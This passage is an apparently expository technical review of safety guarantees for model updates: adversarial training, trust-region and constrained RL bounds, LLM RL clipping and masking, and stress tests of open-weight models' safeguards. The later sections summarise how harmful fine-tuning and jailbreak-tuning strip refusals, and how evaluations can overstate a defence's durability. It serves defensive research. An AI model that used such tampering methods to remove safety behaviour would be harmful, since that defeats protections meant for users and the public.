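Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. The underlying training method, which also penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images, collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, none of four runs ended in collapse, though Pan notes that this is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. On one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under strong attacks. A threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average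 itself had deteriorated, and left the accuracy at 7.9%. This deterioration is also why the reset doesn't rescue ordinary FGSM training.

### What a failed attack proves

PGD also follows gradients, so curvature can mislead it too. In Pan's collapsed network, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD broke the model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that training with two-step PGD collapses at larger values of ε.

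Mądry and colleagues offer the best evidence that PGD is reliable. They ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found similar final losses, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

If the loss in the earlier example is 0.04 lower everywhere, PGD from the original input stops at a loss of 0.688 and finds no error, although the loss at δ = −1 is 1.08. A random start leads to δ = −1 only if it falls below −0.4, which happens 30% of the time, so ten random starts would all miss it about 3% of the time. If only a millionth of the starting points led there, ten starts would almost always miss it.

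Researchers have often mistaken masked gradients for robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were misleading or unusable. Others then adopted five warning signs of masking as a test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) show with a counterexample that a defence can pass this test even when its apparent robustness comes from masking.

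A certificate has to bound the loss over every permitted input, including those that no attack has tried. Wong and colleagues did this for small networks trained with FGSM on handwritten digits, using a solver that calculates robustness exactly. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, accuracy was 97.5% under PGD and verified accuracy was 96.8%, so the estimate from PGD was nearly correct. The calculation would have taken too long with changes of up to 0.3, or for networks trained on larger datasets. Finding the exact worst input is NP-hard in general, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion note, so certificates for larger networks usually rely on looser bounds.

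An input certificate also applies only to the weights it was computed for. After an update, the developer needs a new certificate unless the bound also covers a region of weights that includes the updated ones.

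## Policy updates in reinforcement learning

Unlike an image classifier, a policy influences its own inputs, because each action helps to determine the next situation. Reinforcement learning usually proceeds in rounds. In each round, the developer runs the current policy, records its situations, actions and rewards, and uses the record to choose an update. The record covers only situations that the old policy reached, but the updated policy may reach others.

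### Scoring a new policy on old situations

The return J(π) of a policy π is the total reward it collects on average, where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's. If γ is 0.99 and no step's reward exceeds 1, the return is at most 1/(1−γ) = 100. The advantage A(s,a) is what the old policy would gain, relative to its average in situation s, by taking action a once and then continuing as usual. The exact gain from replacing π with a new policy π′ is

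J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) × the average of A(s,a),

where both the situations and the actions come from π′.

Finding those situations means running π′, which a developer may not want to do before knowing whether the update is safe. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine et al., 2015) instead takes the situations from π and only the actions from π′. The resulting surrogate objective has the same value and gradient as the true return at the old policy. A small enough step that improves the surrogate therefore also improves the return, but we can't tell from the gradient how small the step has to be.

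In the warehouse example from the opening section, the new policy enters the workshop with probability x and acts unsafely there with probability y, so the added risk is xy. If the old policy would have behaved safely in the workshop, the surrogate predicts an added risk of zero.

To find the size of the error in general, let d(s) and d′(s) be the shares of discounted time that the old and new policies spend in situation s. Let Ā(s) be the average advantage there of the actions that π′ chooses. The surrogate's error is then

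error = 1/(1−γ) × Σ (d′(s) − d(s)) Ā(s).

Both factors in the sum are zero when the two policies are the same. Ā is zero because the old policy's advantages average to zero over its own choices. For small updates, each factor grows roughly in proportion to the size of the update, so their product is second-order.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, express the change in situations as

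d′ − d = γ(I − γP′)⁻¹(P′ − P)d,

where P and P′ hold the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the old and new policies. The term (P′ − P)d is the effect of changing one choice. The inverse matrix adds up the consequences over all later steps, which multiplies the effect by at most 1/(1−γ).

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 1. Let V be its average between the two policies' choices, over situations from the old policy. The absolute differences between d′ and d then add up to at most 2γV/(1−γ). If Ā(s) is never larger than ε in size, the error is at most

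2γεV/(1−γ)².

One factor of 1/(1−γ) converts a per-step average into a total, and the other appears because changing an action can affect every later step.

The earlier bound of Schulman and colleagues uses the largest total variation distance in any situation, α, and the largest advantage in size, M. In that case Ā(s) is at most 2αM and V is at most α, which gives the trust-region improvement bound:

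J(π′) ≥ surrogate − 4γMα²/(1−γ)².

A developer who always chooses the policy with the highest right-hand side can never reduce the return, since keeping the old policy has a penalty of zero. But the penalty is severe. With γ = 0.99 it is 39,600Mα², so moving 1% of the probability in a single situation incurs a penalty of about 4M. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that steps based on the theoretical penalty would be very small.

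### The trust region in practice

The practical method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), drops the penalty and instead limits how far the policy may move, maximising the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence from the old policy below a chosen value δ. Limiting the divergence in every situation would be closer to the theory but involve too many constraints. In the TRPO experiments, the average limit worked about as well as the strict one. Newer methods for language models keep this design. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the 2015 bound, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) replaces the worst case with a batch average to make the problem tractable.

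The average gives little weight to changes in situations that the old policy rarely encounters. The old policy never takes the warehouse robot into the workshop, so the robot's behaviour there adds nothing to the average. The probability of unsafe behaviour in the workshop could rise from 0 to 1 without affecting the measured divergence, and the added risk would then be x instead of xy.

Even a limit on every situation gives little protection at ordinary values of δ. Suppose a robot needs 1,000 steps to cross a bridge. It can recover from one stumble, but it falls at the second. The old policy stumbles so rarely that we can ignore it, while the new one stumbles on 0.5% of steps. The surrogate predicts no loss, since one stumble among the old policy's steps does no harm. The KL divergence from the old policy to the new is about 0.005 at every step, so a trust region with δ = 0.01 allows the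 update. But the chance of crossing falls from almost 100% to 4%. (At a stumble rate of 0.1% it would still be 74%.)

A graph of this robot's return against its stumble rate is flat at the start and then drops steeply. Real policies can fail in a similar way. Achiam and colleagues note that neural network policies are known to collapse after bad updates, and give this as a reason for using trust regions, which limit how much each update can change the policy. This limit helps in practice, since Schulman and colleagues found that TRPO tended to improve steadily despite its departures from the theory. Their finding doesn't extend the theoretical guarantee to the larger steps that TRPO takes.

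### A linear limit on cost

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, adds a safety requirement. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for every step in an unsafe state, and a limit on the expected total cost. CPO predicts the new policy's cost with the same kind of surrogate that TRPO uses for reward. It then replaces the surrogates with linear approximations, so that each update solves the following problem:

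maximise gᵀΔ, subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ δ.

Here g is the gradient of the reward surrogate and b is the gradient of the cost surrogate. The number c is the old policy's expected cost minus the limit. If the cost is 9 and the limit is 10, c is −1, and any update with a predicted cost increase of up to 1 satisfies the cost constraint. This is a first-order check on safety. The Fisher matrix F adds second-order information about how far the policy's choices move, but not about how the cost curves.

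The bound on the surrogate's error limits how far the true cost can exceed the limit. An average KL divergence of δ allows an average total variation distance of at most √(δ/2), by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. Substituting this for V gives a worst-case violation of

√(2δ)γε/(1−γ)²,

where ε is now the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any situation. The table gives the violation for δ = 0.01, with a cost of at most 1 per step.

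| γ | Largest possible total cost | Worst-case violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.7ε |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400ε |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 141,000ε |

With γ = 0.99, the bound rules out a violation of 1 only if ε is below about 0.0007. The trust region can't ensure this, because it limits an average, while ε depends on the worst situation. If ε stayed at 1, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹, making steps about 1,400 times shorter. The bound is therefore too loose to certify an update of ordinary size.

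It also covers an idealised update rather than the algorithm Achiam and colleagues ran. The algorithm estimates g, b, c and F from samples, solves the linear problem approximately, and then shortens the step until the sampled surrogate meets the limit. If the policy has already broken the limit and no allowed step would bring it back within the limit, the algorithm takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. The abstract's claim of "near-constraint satisfaction" at each iteration is more accurate than the paper's later claim that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training.

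Achiam and colleagues tested constrained policy optimization (CPO) on simulated robots controlled by small neural networks with two hidden layers. The robots earned rewards for running in a circle or collecting apples, and incurred costs for leaving a safe area or touching bombs. CPO kept the expected cost almost exactly at the limit for the simplest robot and approximately enforced the limit in the other tasks. A rival method that gradually adjusted the penalty on cost far exceeded the limit when a four-legged robot learned to run. A fixed penalty was hard to choose because a value of 1 led to very large costs, while with a value of 5 the robot earned no reward.

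These results are much better than the worst-case bound, partly because in most of the tasks CPO constrained a higher cost that included the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon. This precaution made up for nearly all of the approximation error. Without it, the true cost came close to the limit but didn't reliably stay below it.

The bounds in later methods are still loose. The worst-case cost bounds in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) both have (1−γ)² in the denominator. The 2026 paper notes that the bound loosens as γ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks to match, and that its bounds, like those for CPO, leave out the error from estimating advantages and costs from samples.

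### Long responses from language models

A language model writes a response as a chain of tokens, and its situation at each step is the prompt plus the text so far. Developers usually don't discount the reward, so γ is 1 and the bounds above become infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive an exact formula for responses of up to T tokens. Let R be the reward for a response, and let ρₜ be the new model's probability for token t divided by the old model's. Averaging over responses from the old model,

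J(π′) − J(π) = E[R Σ(ρₜ − 1)] − E[R Σ(ρₜ − 1)(1 − ρₜ₊₁ρₜ₊₂…ρ_T)].

The first average is the surrogate, which adds up the effects of changing the choice at each position alone while the old model generates all the other tokens. The rest of the formula contains the effects that arise only when choices change at two or more positions.

Suppose a response has two tokens and fails only if both are bad, and an update raises the chance of a bad token from 0.1 to 0.2 at each position. The success rate falls from 0.99 to 0.96, a loss of 0.03. The surrogate predicts a loss of only 0.02 because it adds the losses from changing each position alone, which are 0.01 each. It leaves out the product of the two changes, which accounts for the other 0.01.

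A response with T tokens has T(T−1)/2 pairs of positions, so the error can grow with the square of T. For rewards between 0 and 1, the classical bound on the error is 2T(T−1)α², where α is the largest total variation distance at any token. The robot on the bridge comes within a factor of four of this bound, because its chance of falling is about T(T−1)q²/2 when its stumble rate q is low. So a better proof could not remove the growth with T² when α is all we know about the update.

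Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound that grows more slowly by using KL divergences, which add up along a response. If the divergence at every token is at most δ, the divergence between the two models' texts after t tokens is at most tδ. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most √(tδ/2). This limit grows with the square root of t rather than with t, so summing it over T positions gives a bound that grows as T^1.5. Their mixed bound uses K, the expected divergence over the whole response. The table shows all three bounds for δ = 0.0001 and K = 0.01, the values in their example.

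| Response length T | Classical: T(T−1)δ | New: (4/3)T^1.5 δ | Mixed: 2T√(δK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 105 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 4,096 | 1,677 | 35 | 8.2 |
| 16,384 | 26,842 | 280 | 33 |

The mixed bound grows in proportion to T only if K stays the same as responses get longer. But K is a sum over tokens. If the average divergence per token stays the same, K rises to 0.04 at 16,384 tokens and the bound rises to 66, so the bound again grows as T^1.5.

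Li and colleagues reduce the bound at 4,096 tokens to 4.1 by also using measured total variation distances, and describe their guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long responses. This bound is far below 1,677, but the reward can't exceed 1, so the largest possible gain is 1. To certify an improvement, the surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than 4.1, which would itself be evidence that the surrogate had failed. Their experiments also allowed much larger divergences than the example. At the δ of 0.05 used in training, the T^1.5 bound for 4,096 tokens, in the form that applies to large divergences, is about 2,580.

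### Dropping whole responses

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard method for language models, uses a simpler safeguard. Once ρₜ leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, PPO clips the objective so that moving that token's probability further in the same direction no longer improves it. GRPO, a common variant, uses the same clipping but scores each response against others for the same prompt.

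Clipping changes the training signal but doesn't reduce the difference between the two models. That difference can be large even before an update. Developers usually generate responses with one program and train with another, and small numerical differences between the programs can change the probabilities even when the weights are the same. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, a tiny numerical difference can send a token through different parts. Li and colleagues give an example in which a token's probability is 0.9 in one program and about 0.001 in the other. Discarding that token's gradient doesn't help with the tokens after it, because they still follow a token that the other program would rarely have produced.

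Trust region masking discards whole responses instead of clipping single tokens. At each training step, it computes the KL divergence at every token and drops any response in which a token's divergence exceeds the limit δ. Every token in the remaining responses is therefore within the limit, which clipping can't ensure. The limit must apply to each token because the average can be small even when the policy changes a lot in one context. If one context occurs with probability p and has a divergence of 1, and all others have a divergence of 0, the expected total is only p, however bad the change in that context is.

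This still isn't enough for the bound, which requires the limit to hold in every context the model could reach, including those absent from the batch. Li and colleagues note that masking is redundant if the limit holds everywhere, since it never drops a response, and that the bound doesn't apply if the limit fails anywhere, even when masking drops very few responses. They see masking as a way to test whether the limit holds and to keep destructive gradients out of training, and recommend checking that at least 70% of responses pass.

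Such a test can refute the assumption but can't prove it. If 500 sampled responses all pass, up to about 0.6% of responses could still break the limit, at 95% confidence. The algorithm also measures the divergence before each gradient step, so the new weights are untested until the next measurement.

Li and colleagues do prove a guarantee that doesn't need the limit to hold everywhere:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ masked surrogate − B − r − D.

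The masked surrogate counts only the responses that pass, r is the share of responses that the method drops, and D is the total variation distance between the two models' distributions over whole responses. If 30% of responses fail, r alone subtracts 0.3 from the guaranteed gain. B limits the error on the responses that pass, but B can be very large. The proof keeps each ρₜ between e^−τ and e^τ, so the effect of the remaining tokens can be as large as e^((T−t)τ) − 1. With τ = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens to go, that is about 22,000. Li and colleagues say this result describes what masking could certify in principle, not the update their algorithm makes.

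Masking worked better as a practical safeguard. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion weights, on mathematics problems. PPO clipping increased the mismatch between the two programs, while masking kept it bounded and scores on a mathematics competition kept improving. Limits of 0.1 on the largest divergence and 0.002 on the average each failed alone but worked together. A drawback is that longer responses are more likely to break a limit. If each token does so with probability 0.0001, about 66% of responses with 4,096 tokens pass, but only 19% of those with 16,384.

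### Measuring each token's change better

Qi, Zhou and colleagues argue that PPO's clipping is poorly suited to language models because it depends on the ratio of a token's new and old probabilities rather than their difference. Raising a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, so PPO clips the update even though less than 1% of the probability mass has moved. Lowering a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which is within the usual range even though 19% of the mass has moved.

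Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) blocks an update that would push a token's probability further from its old value if the total variation distance is already above a threshold. Computing this distance over a full vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO compares only the probability of the chosen token, or of the 20 most likely tokens plus the chosen one. Either approximation can underestimate the true distance but never overestimate it, so a low value doesn't certify that the distribution has moved only a little.

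Qi, Zhou and colleagues support the method with two improvement bounds. One is the classical bound with its T² penalty. The other is

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ surrogate − 4ξW,

where ξ is the largest possible reward in size and W is the expected total variation distance added up over all the tokens. They recommend this version for long responses because it avoids the factor of T². However, it can never certify an improvement. The average of |ρₜ − 1| is twice the total variation distance, so the surrogate is at most 2ξW, and the right-hand side is never above −2ξW. It can only limit how far the reward might fall.

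The experiments are more useful than this bound. Qi, Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should reach nearly 100%. Methods without a trust region collapsed even at a very low learning rate, while DPPO reached nearly perfect scores. Training also failed when the trust region was built around recomputed probabilities instead of the probabilities from the program that generated the responses.

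Blocking only the updates that penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 was enough to prevent the collapse. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates. Raising the threshold to 0.8 didn't prevent the collapse. A small fraction of bad updates can therefore ruin a long training run, and averaging over all updates could easily hide them.

In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that a change at the start of a response affects more later tokens than a change near the end. Their method, cumulative prefix-divergence policy optimisation (CPPO), gives each token a weight that falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0.8 at the end. It applies the threshold to the weighted divergence, so later tokens may change more. CPPO also keeps a running total of the divergence and tightens the threshold for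 the next token when the average exceeds a budget.

The resulting bound still grows as T² but has a smaller constant. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, Mao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.15 and a budget of 0.015. With 8,000 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, a uniform threshold gives an error bound of about 2.9 million, and CPPO reduces it to about 360,000. Both bounds are far too large compared with the maximum reward to be useful as certificates. As with trust region masking, the bound also assumes that every token stays within the limits, but CPPO blocks only some of the updates that would move tokens further away.

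Mao and colleagues compared the methods on four versions of Qwen3. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three years of a mathematics competition, using each method's best result within a fixed number of training steps. TRM-Max is trust region masking with a limit on the largest divergence, and TRM-Avg limits the average.

| Model | GRPO | TRM-Max | TRM-Avg | DPPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
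| 1.7B | 27.9 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 28.2 | 31.9 |
| 1.7B base | 8.9 | 9.7 | 11.7 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| 8B base | 24.0 | 26.7 | 28.0 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| 30B base | 38.2 | 20.3 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 54.8 |

CPPO did best on all four. The comparison with DPPO is fairly well controlled, since the two methods used the same approximation of divergence and the same basic threshold. Randomly reassigning the thresholds to different positions lowered the score, which supports the idea that early tokens matter more. Each score is a method's best result on the test problems, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic, and a run can score well even if it collapses later.

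TRM-Max is the method most closely tied to the theory because it checks the largest divergence in each response. However, it scored lowest on the 30B model. TRM-Max tends to drop long responses, and the 30B runs allowed the longest ones, up to about 16,000 tokens, which may partly explain the low score. Mao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Harms outside the reward

Even a tight improvement bound would certify only the reward that the developer measures. In the mathematics experiments, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. If an update made the model add dangerous advice to every solution without changing its accuracy, the reward would stay the same and the bound would not reveal the problem. Null-space constrained policy optimisation, described earlier, protects general ability during reinforcement learning because a safety reward doesn't measure it.

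The reward can also be inaccurate for the things it does measure. Qi, Zhou and colleagues ran DPPO on general conversations, using a second network's scores as the reward, and reached higher scores faster than with GRPO. A guarantee of improvement would apply to those scores, including the second network's mistakes. The trained model also did very well on AlpacaEval, a separate test in which a language model compares answers, but that test mainly measures answer quality rather than safety.

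Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits only the costs defined in its cost function, so a robot that injures someone in a state labelled safe incurs no cost. The limit also applies to the average over many runs rather than to each run. An expected cost of 10 could mean a cost of 10 every time, or no cost in nine runs and 100 in the tenth.

A limit on the divergence covers more than a bound on reward or cost, because total variation distance limits the change in the probability of any event, measured or not. In Li and colleagues' example, the expected KL divergence over a whole response is 0.01, so by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any kind of response can change by at most about 7 percentage points. If the old model almost never caused a particular harm, the KL divergence gives a tighter limit of about 1% on the harm's new probability q, since −ln(1−q) can't exceed 0.01. This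 argument needs no surrogate or advantage estimates, and response length matters only through the total divergence.

A 1% chance of a serious harm may still be far too high. The allowance also applies again to each new update unless the developer always measures the divergence from the original model. In addition, the divergence is an average over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has a divergence of 5, which is enough to raise the probability of a harmful response from almost zero to 99%. That prompt adds only 0.0005 to the average, and a developer who samples a few thousand prompts will probably miss it.

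## Stress tests that retrain or perturb the model

The guarantees for policy updates are loose because they must allow for any effect the approximation might miss. A stress test avoids the approximation: the tester trains the model further or adds noise to its weights, then measures its safety. Like the one-step retraining test described earlier, this captures effects of every order, but only for the change that the tester made.

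### Searching for the most damaging change

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) stress-tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five had defences meant to preserve their refusals. Of the nine kinds of change tested, two were full and LoRA fine-tuning on harmless text, six were fine-tuning on harmful answers in various forms, and one altered the model's internal representations while it ran, without changing its weights.

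StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automated judge, measured safety. The judge scores each response from 0 to 1, and a response scores high only if it complies with the request and is specific and convincing. A set of 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, measured usefulness.

The damage from fine-tuning depends on the training settings, so Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each model and each kind of fine-tuning. A search program picked each trial's learning rate, number of steps, prompt format and other settings, using the results of earlier trials. The team then discarded every trial in which the MMLU-Pro score fell by more than 10% of its original value, and reported the most harmful of the rest.

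All 21 models had a worst-case harm score above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst case was 0.86 to 0.90, though Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before any change, so the changes did not cause all of the harm measured. The most effective kind of change was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply when a request has a particular framing. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain full fine-tuning on harmful answers. In preliminary tests, larger models were no more resistant. LoRA training on harmful answers brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and the version with 8 billion weights to 0.83.

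Fine-tuning on harmless data did less damage, with an average score of 0.35 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.85 for the malicious changes. But the search looked for the most harmful settings even when the data was harmless, so a typical developer's run would probably do less damage than this.

For malicious changes, the bias is instead toward underestimating harm. Apart from measurement noise, the highest score found is a lower limit on the harm a change could cause, because a longer search or different data might produce a more harmful change. In a separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to 0.7.

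### Random changes and the safety basin

Adding random noise to the weights is a simpler test, since it needs no training data. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, used it on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They picked a random direction and scaled it so that a step of size 1 would change each layer's weights by an amount equal to the norm of that layer's weights. They then measured the attack success rate on 80 harmful requests at 20 points along that direction.

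"Navigating the Safety Landscape" found that safety stayed level when a model's weights were perturbed slightly, then dropped almost all at once as the perturbation grew. The paper calls the level region a safety basin. General ability was highest at the original weights and declined gradually. The paper's summary score, VISAGE, averages the safety margin (100 minus the attack success rate, in percent) over perturbations of up to half the length of each layer's weight vector. The paper reports that models with higher scores were safer after fine-tuning, but four models are too few to establish this as a rule.

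The basin's level floor partly reflects how safety was measured. If a model always picks its most likely response, its probability of refusing can fall from 99% to 55% without changing the number of refusals. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that the basin appears mainly when they score generated answers, and the curve is smooth when they score likelihoods. They argue that the scoring method isn't the whole explanation, because the wording of answers often changes inside the basin while the answers stay correct.

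A wide basin is weak evidence that a model will stay safe under further training because a random step, like the random updates discussed earlier, almost entirely misses the directions that affect safety. If safety depends on 10 directions out of a million, a random step of length one has an expected squared overlap with them of 0.00001, while a training step of the same length can lie entirely within them and have a squared overlap of 1. A random step would have to be about 316 times as long to move as far along them.

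Testing more random directions doesn't solve the problem. In this example, the chance that a random direction has even ten times the expected overlap is about 5 in 10¹⁷. Peng, Chen and colleagues found that three directions gave nearly the same average as eight, and took this as a sign that their score is stable. It is, but we'd expect random directions in a space this large to agree whether or not the model also has a few very sharp directions.

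*AsFT* (2025) formally defines the basin as the set of steps along two random directions, up to a maximum size, that keep the attack success rate below a threshold. The definition therefore requires nothing of the direction that training takes.

Chen and colleagues compared random directions with chosen ones, using steps of the same length. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave safety intact at a small noise level. But when they searched for the worst direction, every capability collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. The direction towards another official version of the same model behaved much like a random one. The model tolerated only smaller steps along the direction from training on Alpaca. Along the direction from ten training steps on harmful data, safety collapsed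 quickly while other abilities survived. These results agree with the earlier finding that training updates line up with directions of high curvature.

### How the settings decide the result

*TAMPERBENCH* describes a defence, Booster, that passes a weak test but fails a stronger one. Booster is a form of safety training that limits how much a single step of harmful fine-tuning would help a model produce harmful answers. Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings against a weakened test, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, where it cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength test, every defended model in this comparison scored at least 0.82.

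The weak test is still informative for a company that controls how its customers fine-tune a model and expects a little bad data, but not for an open-weight model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that the attacker then controls the whole training budget. Booster's failure resembles the collapse of image classifiers trained with FGSM, where training against a one-step attack didn't protect against a longer one.

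Earlier work had shown that small changes in a test can reverse its result. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a defence called TAR and reported that it was the first to withstand the paper's own attempts to break it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to *A Few Steps Further*, they overturned the original conclusions by repeating the attack with different random seeds, or by changing the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt template or data. None of these changes requires an attack designed for the particular defence. Qi, Wei and colleagues warn that such evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are, and recommend limiting claims to a narrow, well-defined threat.

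Random seeds matter for harmless training too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models and two datasets. Measured harmfulness varied, often substantially, with the seed, the number of epochs, the dataset and the base model. Testing a single trained model once is therefore not a reliable way to assess the recipe that produced it.

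### Measuring safety alongside capability

A model can also pass a safety test because it has stopped working. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on how much usefulness a model could lose, the most harmful setting for Qwen3-8B reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The judge gave its answers a high harm score, but a model that degraded may give an attacker little practical help.

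Low harm scores are just as hard to interpret without a measure of capability. After malicious training, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average harm score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The small model scored lower because its harmful answers were less detailed and less convincing. It refused almost as rarely as the large one (12% of the time against 10%). In the maps by Peng, Chen and colleagues, a Llama 2 model without safety training sometimes repeated its instructions instead of answering, and the software counted this as a refusal.

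TAR shows both effects. It lowered the worst-case harm score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, and the defended model still refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious training, compared with 10% for the undefended model, so some of the protection seems real. But before any tampering, the defended model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the original. At 18%, the permitted 10% loss of usefulness is about 10 questions out of 560, which is close to the sampling error.

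Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that researchers should choose fine-tuning settings as practitioners do, by how well the model learns a task, and measure safety at those settings. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and tested the resulting models on 1,840 unsafe requests.

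In their experiments, broken models often looked dangerous rather than harmless. They trained Qwen-3-4B on ARC, a set of school science questions whose answers are single letters. Its accuracy rose from 78.2% to 86.9%, while the share of its responses that an automated judge marked unsafe rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. But the trained model also tended to answer safety questions with single letters, many of which the judge marked unsafe. A developer who looked only at the safety score would conclude that training on science questions had made the model much more harmful.

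A model that answers everything with one letter can still do well on a multiple-choice test like MMLU-Pro, so such a test might not catch this fault. The model would probably also get a low harm score on StrongREJECT, because a single letter contains no useful detail, so it could appear both safe and capable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring the perplexity of the responses (how improbable the text is under another language model), which rises when the text stops making sense.

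Even when responses were coherent, safety tests didn't always give the same result. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on general instructions, the share of harmful responses fell between the first and fifth epochs, while the share that complied with the request rose. These two measures can disagree because a response can comply with an unsafe request in a harmless way.

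### Limiting the worst cases during training

An average safety score can hide a few serious failures. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss on 95 safety examples by 0.1 each and raises it on five others by 1.9 each. The average change is zero, but the model is now about 85% less likely to give the safe answer on each of the five.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, instead limit how many examples may get worse. Let Δℓᵢ be the rise in the loss on the safe answer to example i, compared with the model before fine-tuning. Their chance constraint requires

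(number of examples with Δℓᵢ > τ)/n ≤ α,

where n is the number of safety examples, τ is the largest acceptable rise and α is the fraction of examples that may exceed it. They used τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, so at most 5% of the safe answers may become more than about 10% less likely.

A count has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a ramp that is never smaller than the count:

average of max(1 + β(Δℓᵢ − τ), 0) ≤ α.

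With the paper's value of β = 10, the ramp simplifies to 10 times Δℓᵢ when the loss rises and zero when it falls. The constraint then caps the average rise at 0.005, counting improvements as zero. The example above has an average rise of 0.095, so it fails. At this setting, the method works mainly by preventing improvements on some examples from offsetting damage to others, and it gives no extra weight to the worst cases. With 5,000 safety examples, the loss on one could rise by 25, making its safe answer practically impossible, and the update would still pass if no other loss rose.

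During training, Entesari and Fazlyab's method leaves the task gradient unchanged if the next step would satisfy the constraint to first order, and otherwise makes the smallest correction that does. Like SPF, the gradient projection method described earlier, it repeats a first-order check at every step. Their guarantee requires exact gradients, but they estimate gradients from small batches during training, so the evidence for the method comes from testing the finished model.

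They fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful, and collected answers to 700 new harmful prompts. A classifier gave each answer a probability of being harmful. The harm score is the share of answers scoring above 0.4. The quantile measure, HS_q90, is the 90th percentile of these probabilities, so about 70 of the 700 answers exceed it. If the worst fifth of the answers became more harmful, HS_q90 would rise even if the harm score stayed the same.

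The table shows results for school mathematics, the hardest task, averaged over three runs per fine-tuning method. SafeLoRA is an earlier defence that adjusts the finished update to fit the difference between a model's aligned and unaligned versions.

| Qwen-3.5 model | 4B: harm score | 4B: HS_q90 | 4B: accuracy | 9B: harm score | 9B: HS_q90 | 9B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 0.707 | 28.0% | 43.4% | 0.715 | 38.0% |
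| After safety training | 35.0% | 0.738 | 17.0% | 54.6% | 0.781 | 25.0% |
| Then ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 0.945 | 63.3% | 68.1% | 0.947 | 30.0% |
| Then SafeLoRA | 35.8% | 0.720 | 13.5% | 50.1% | 0.760 | 25.8% |
| Then chance-constrained | 36.0% | 0.780 | 26.7% | 54.8% | 0.857 | 32.5% |

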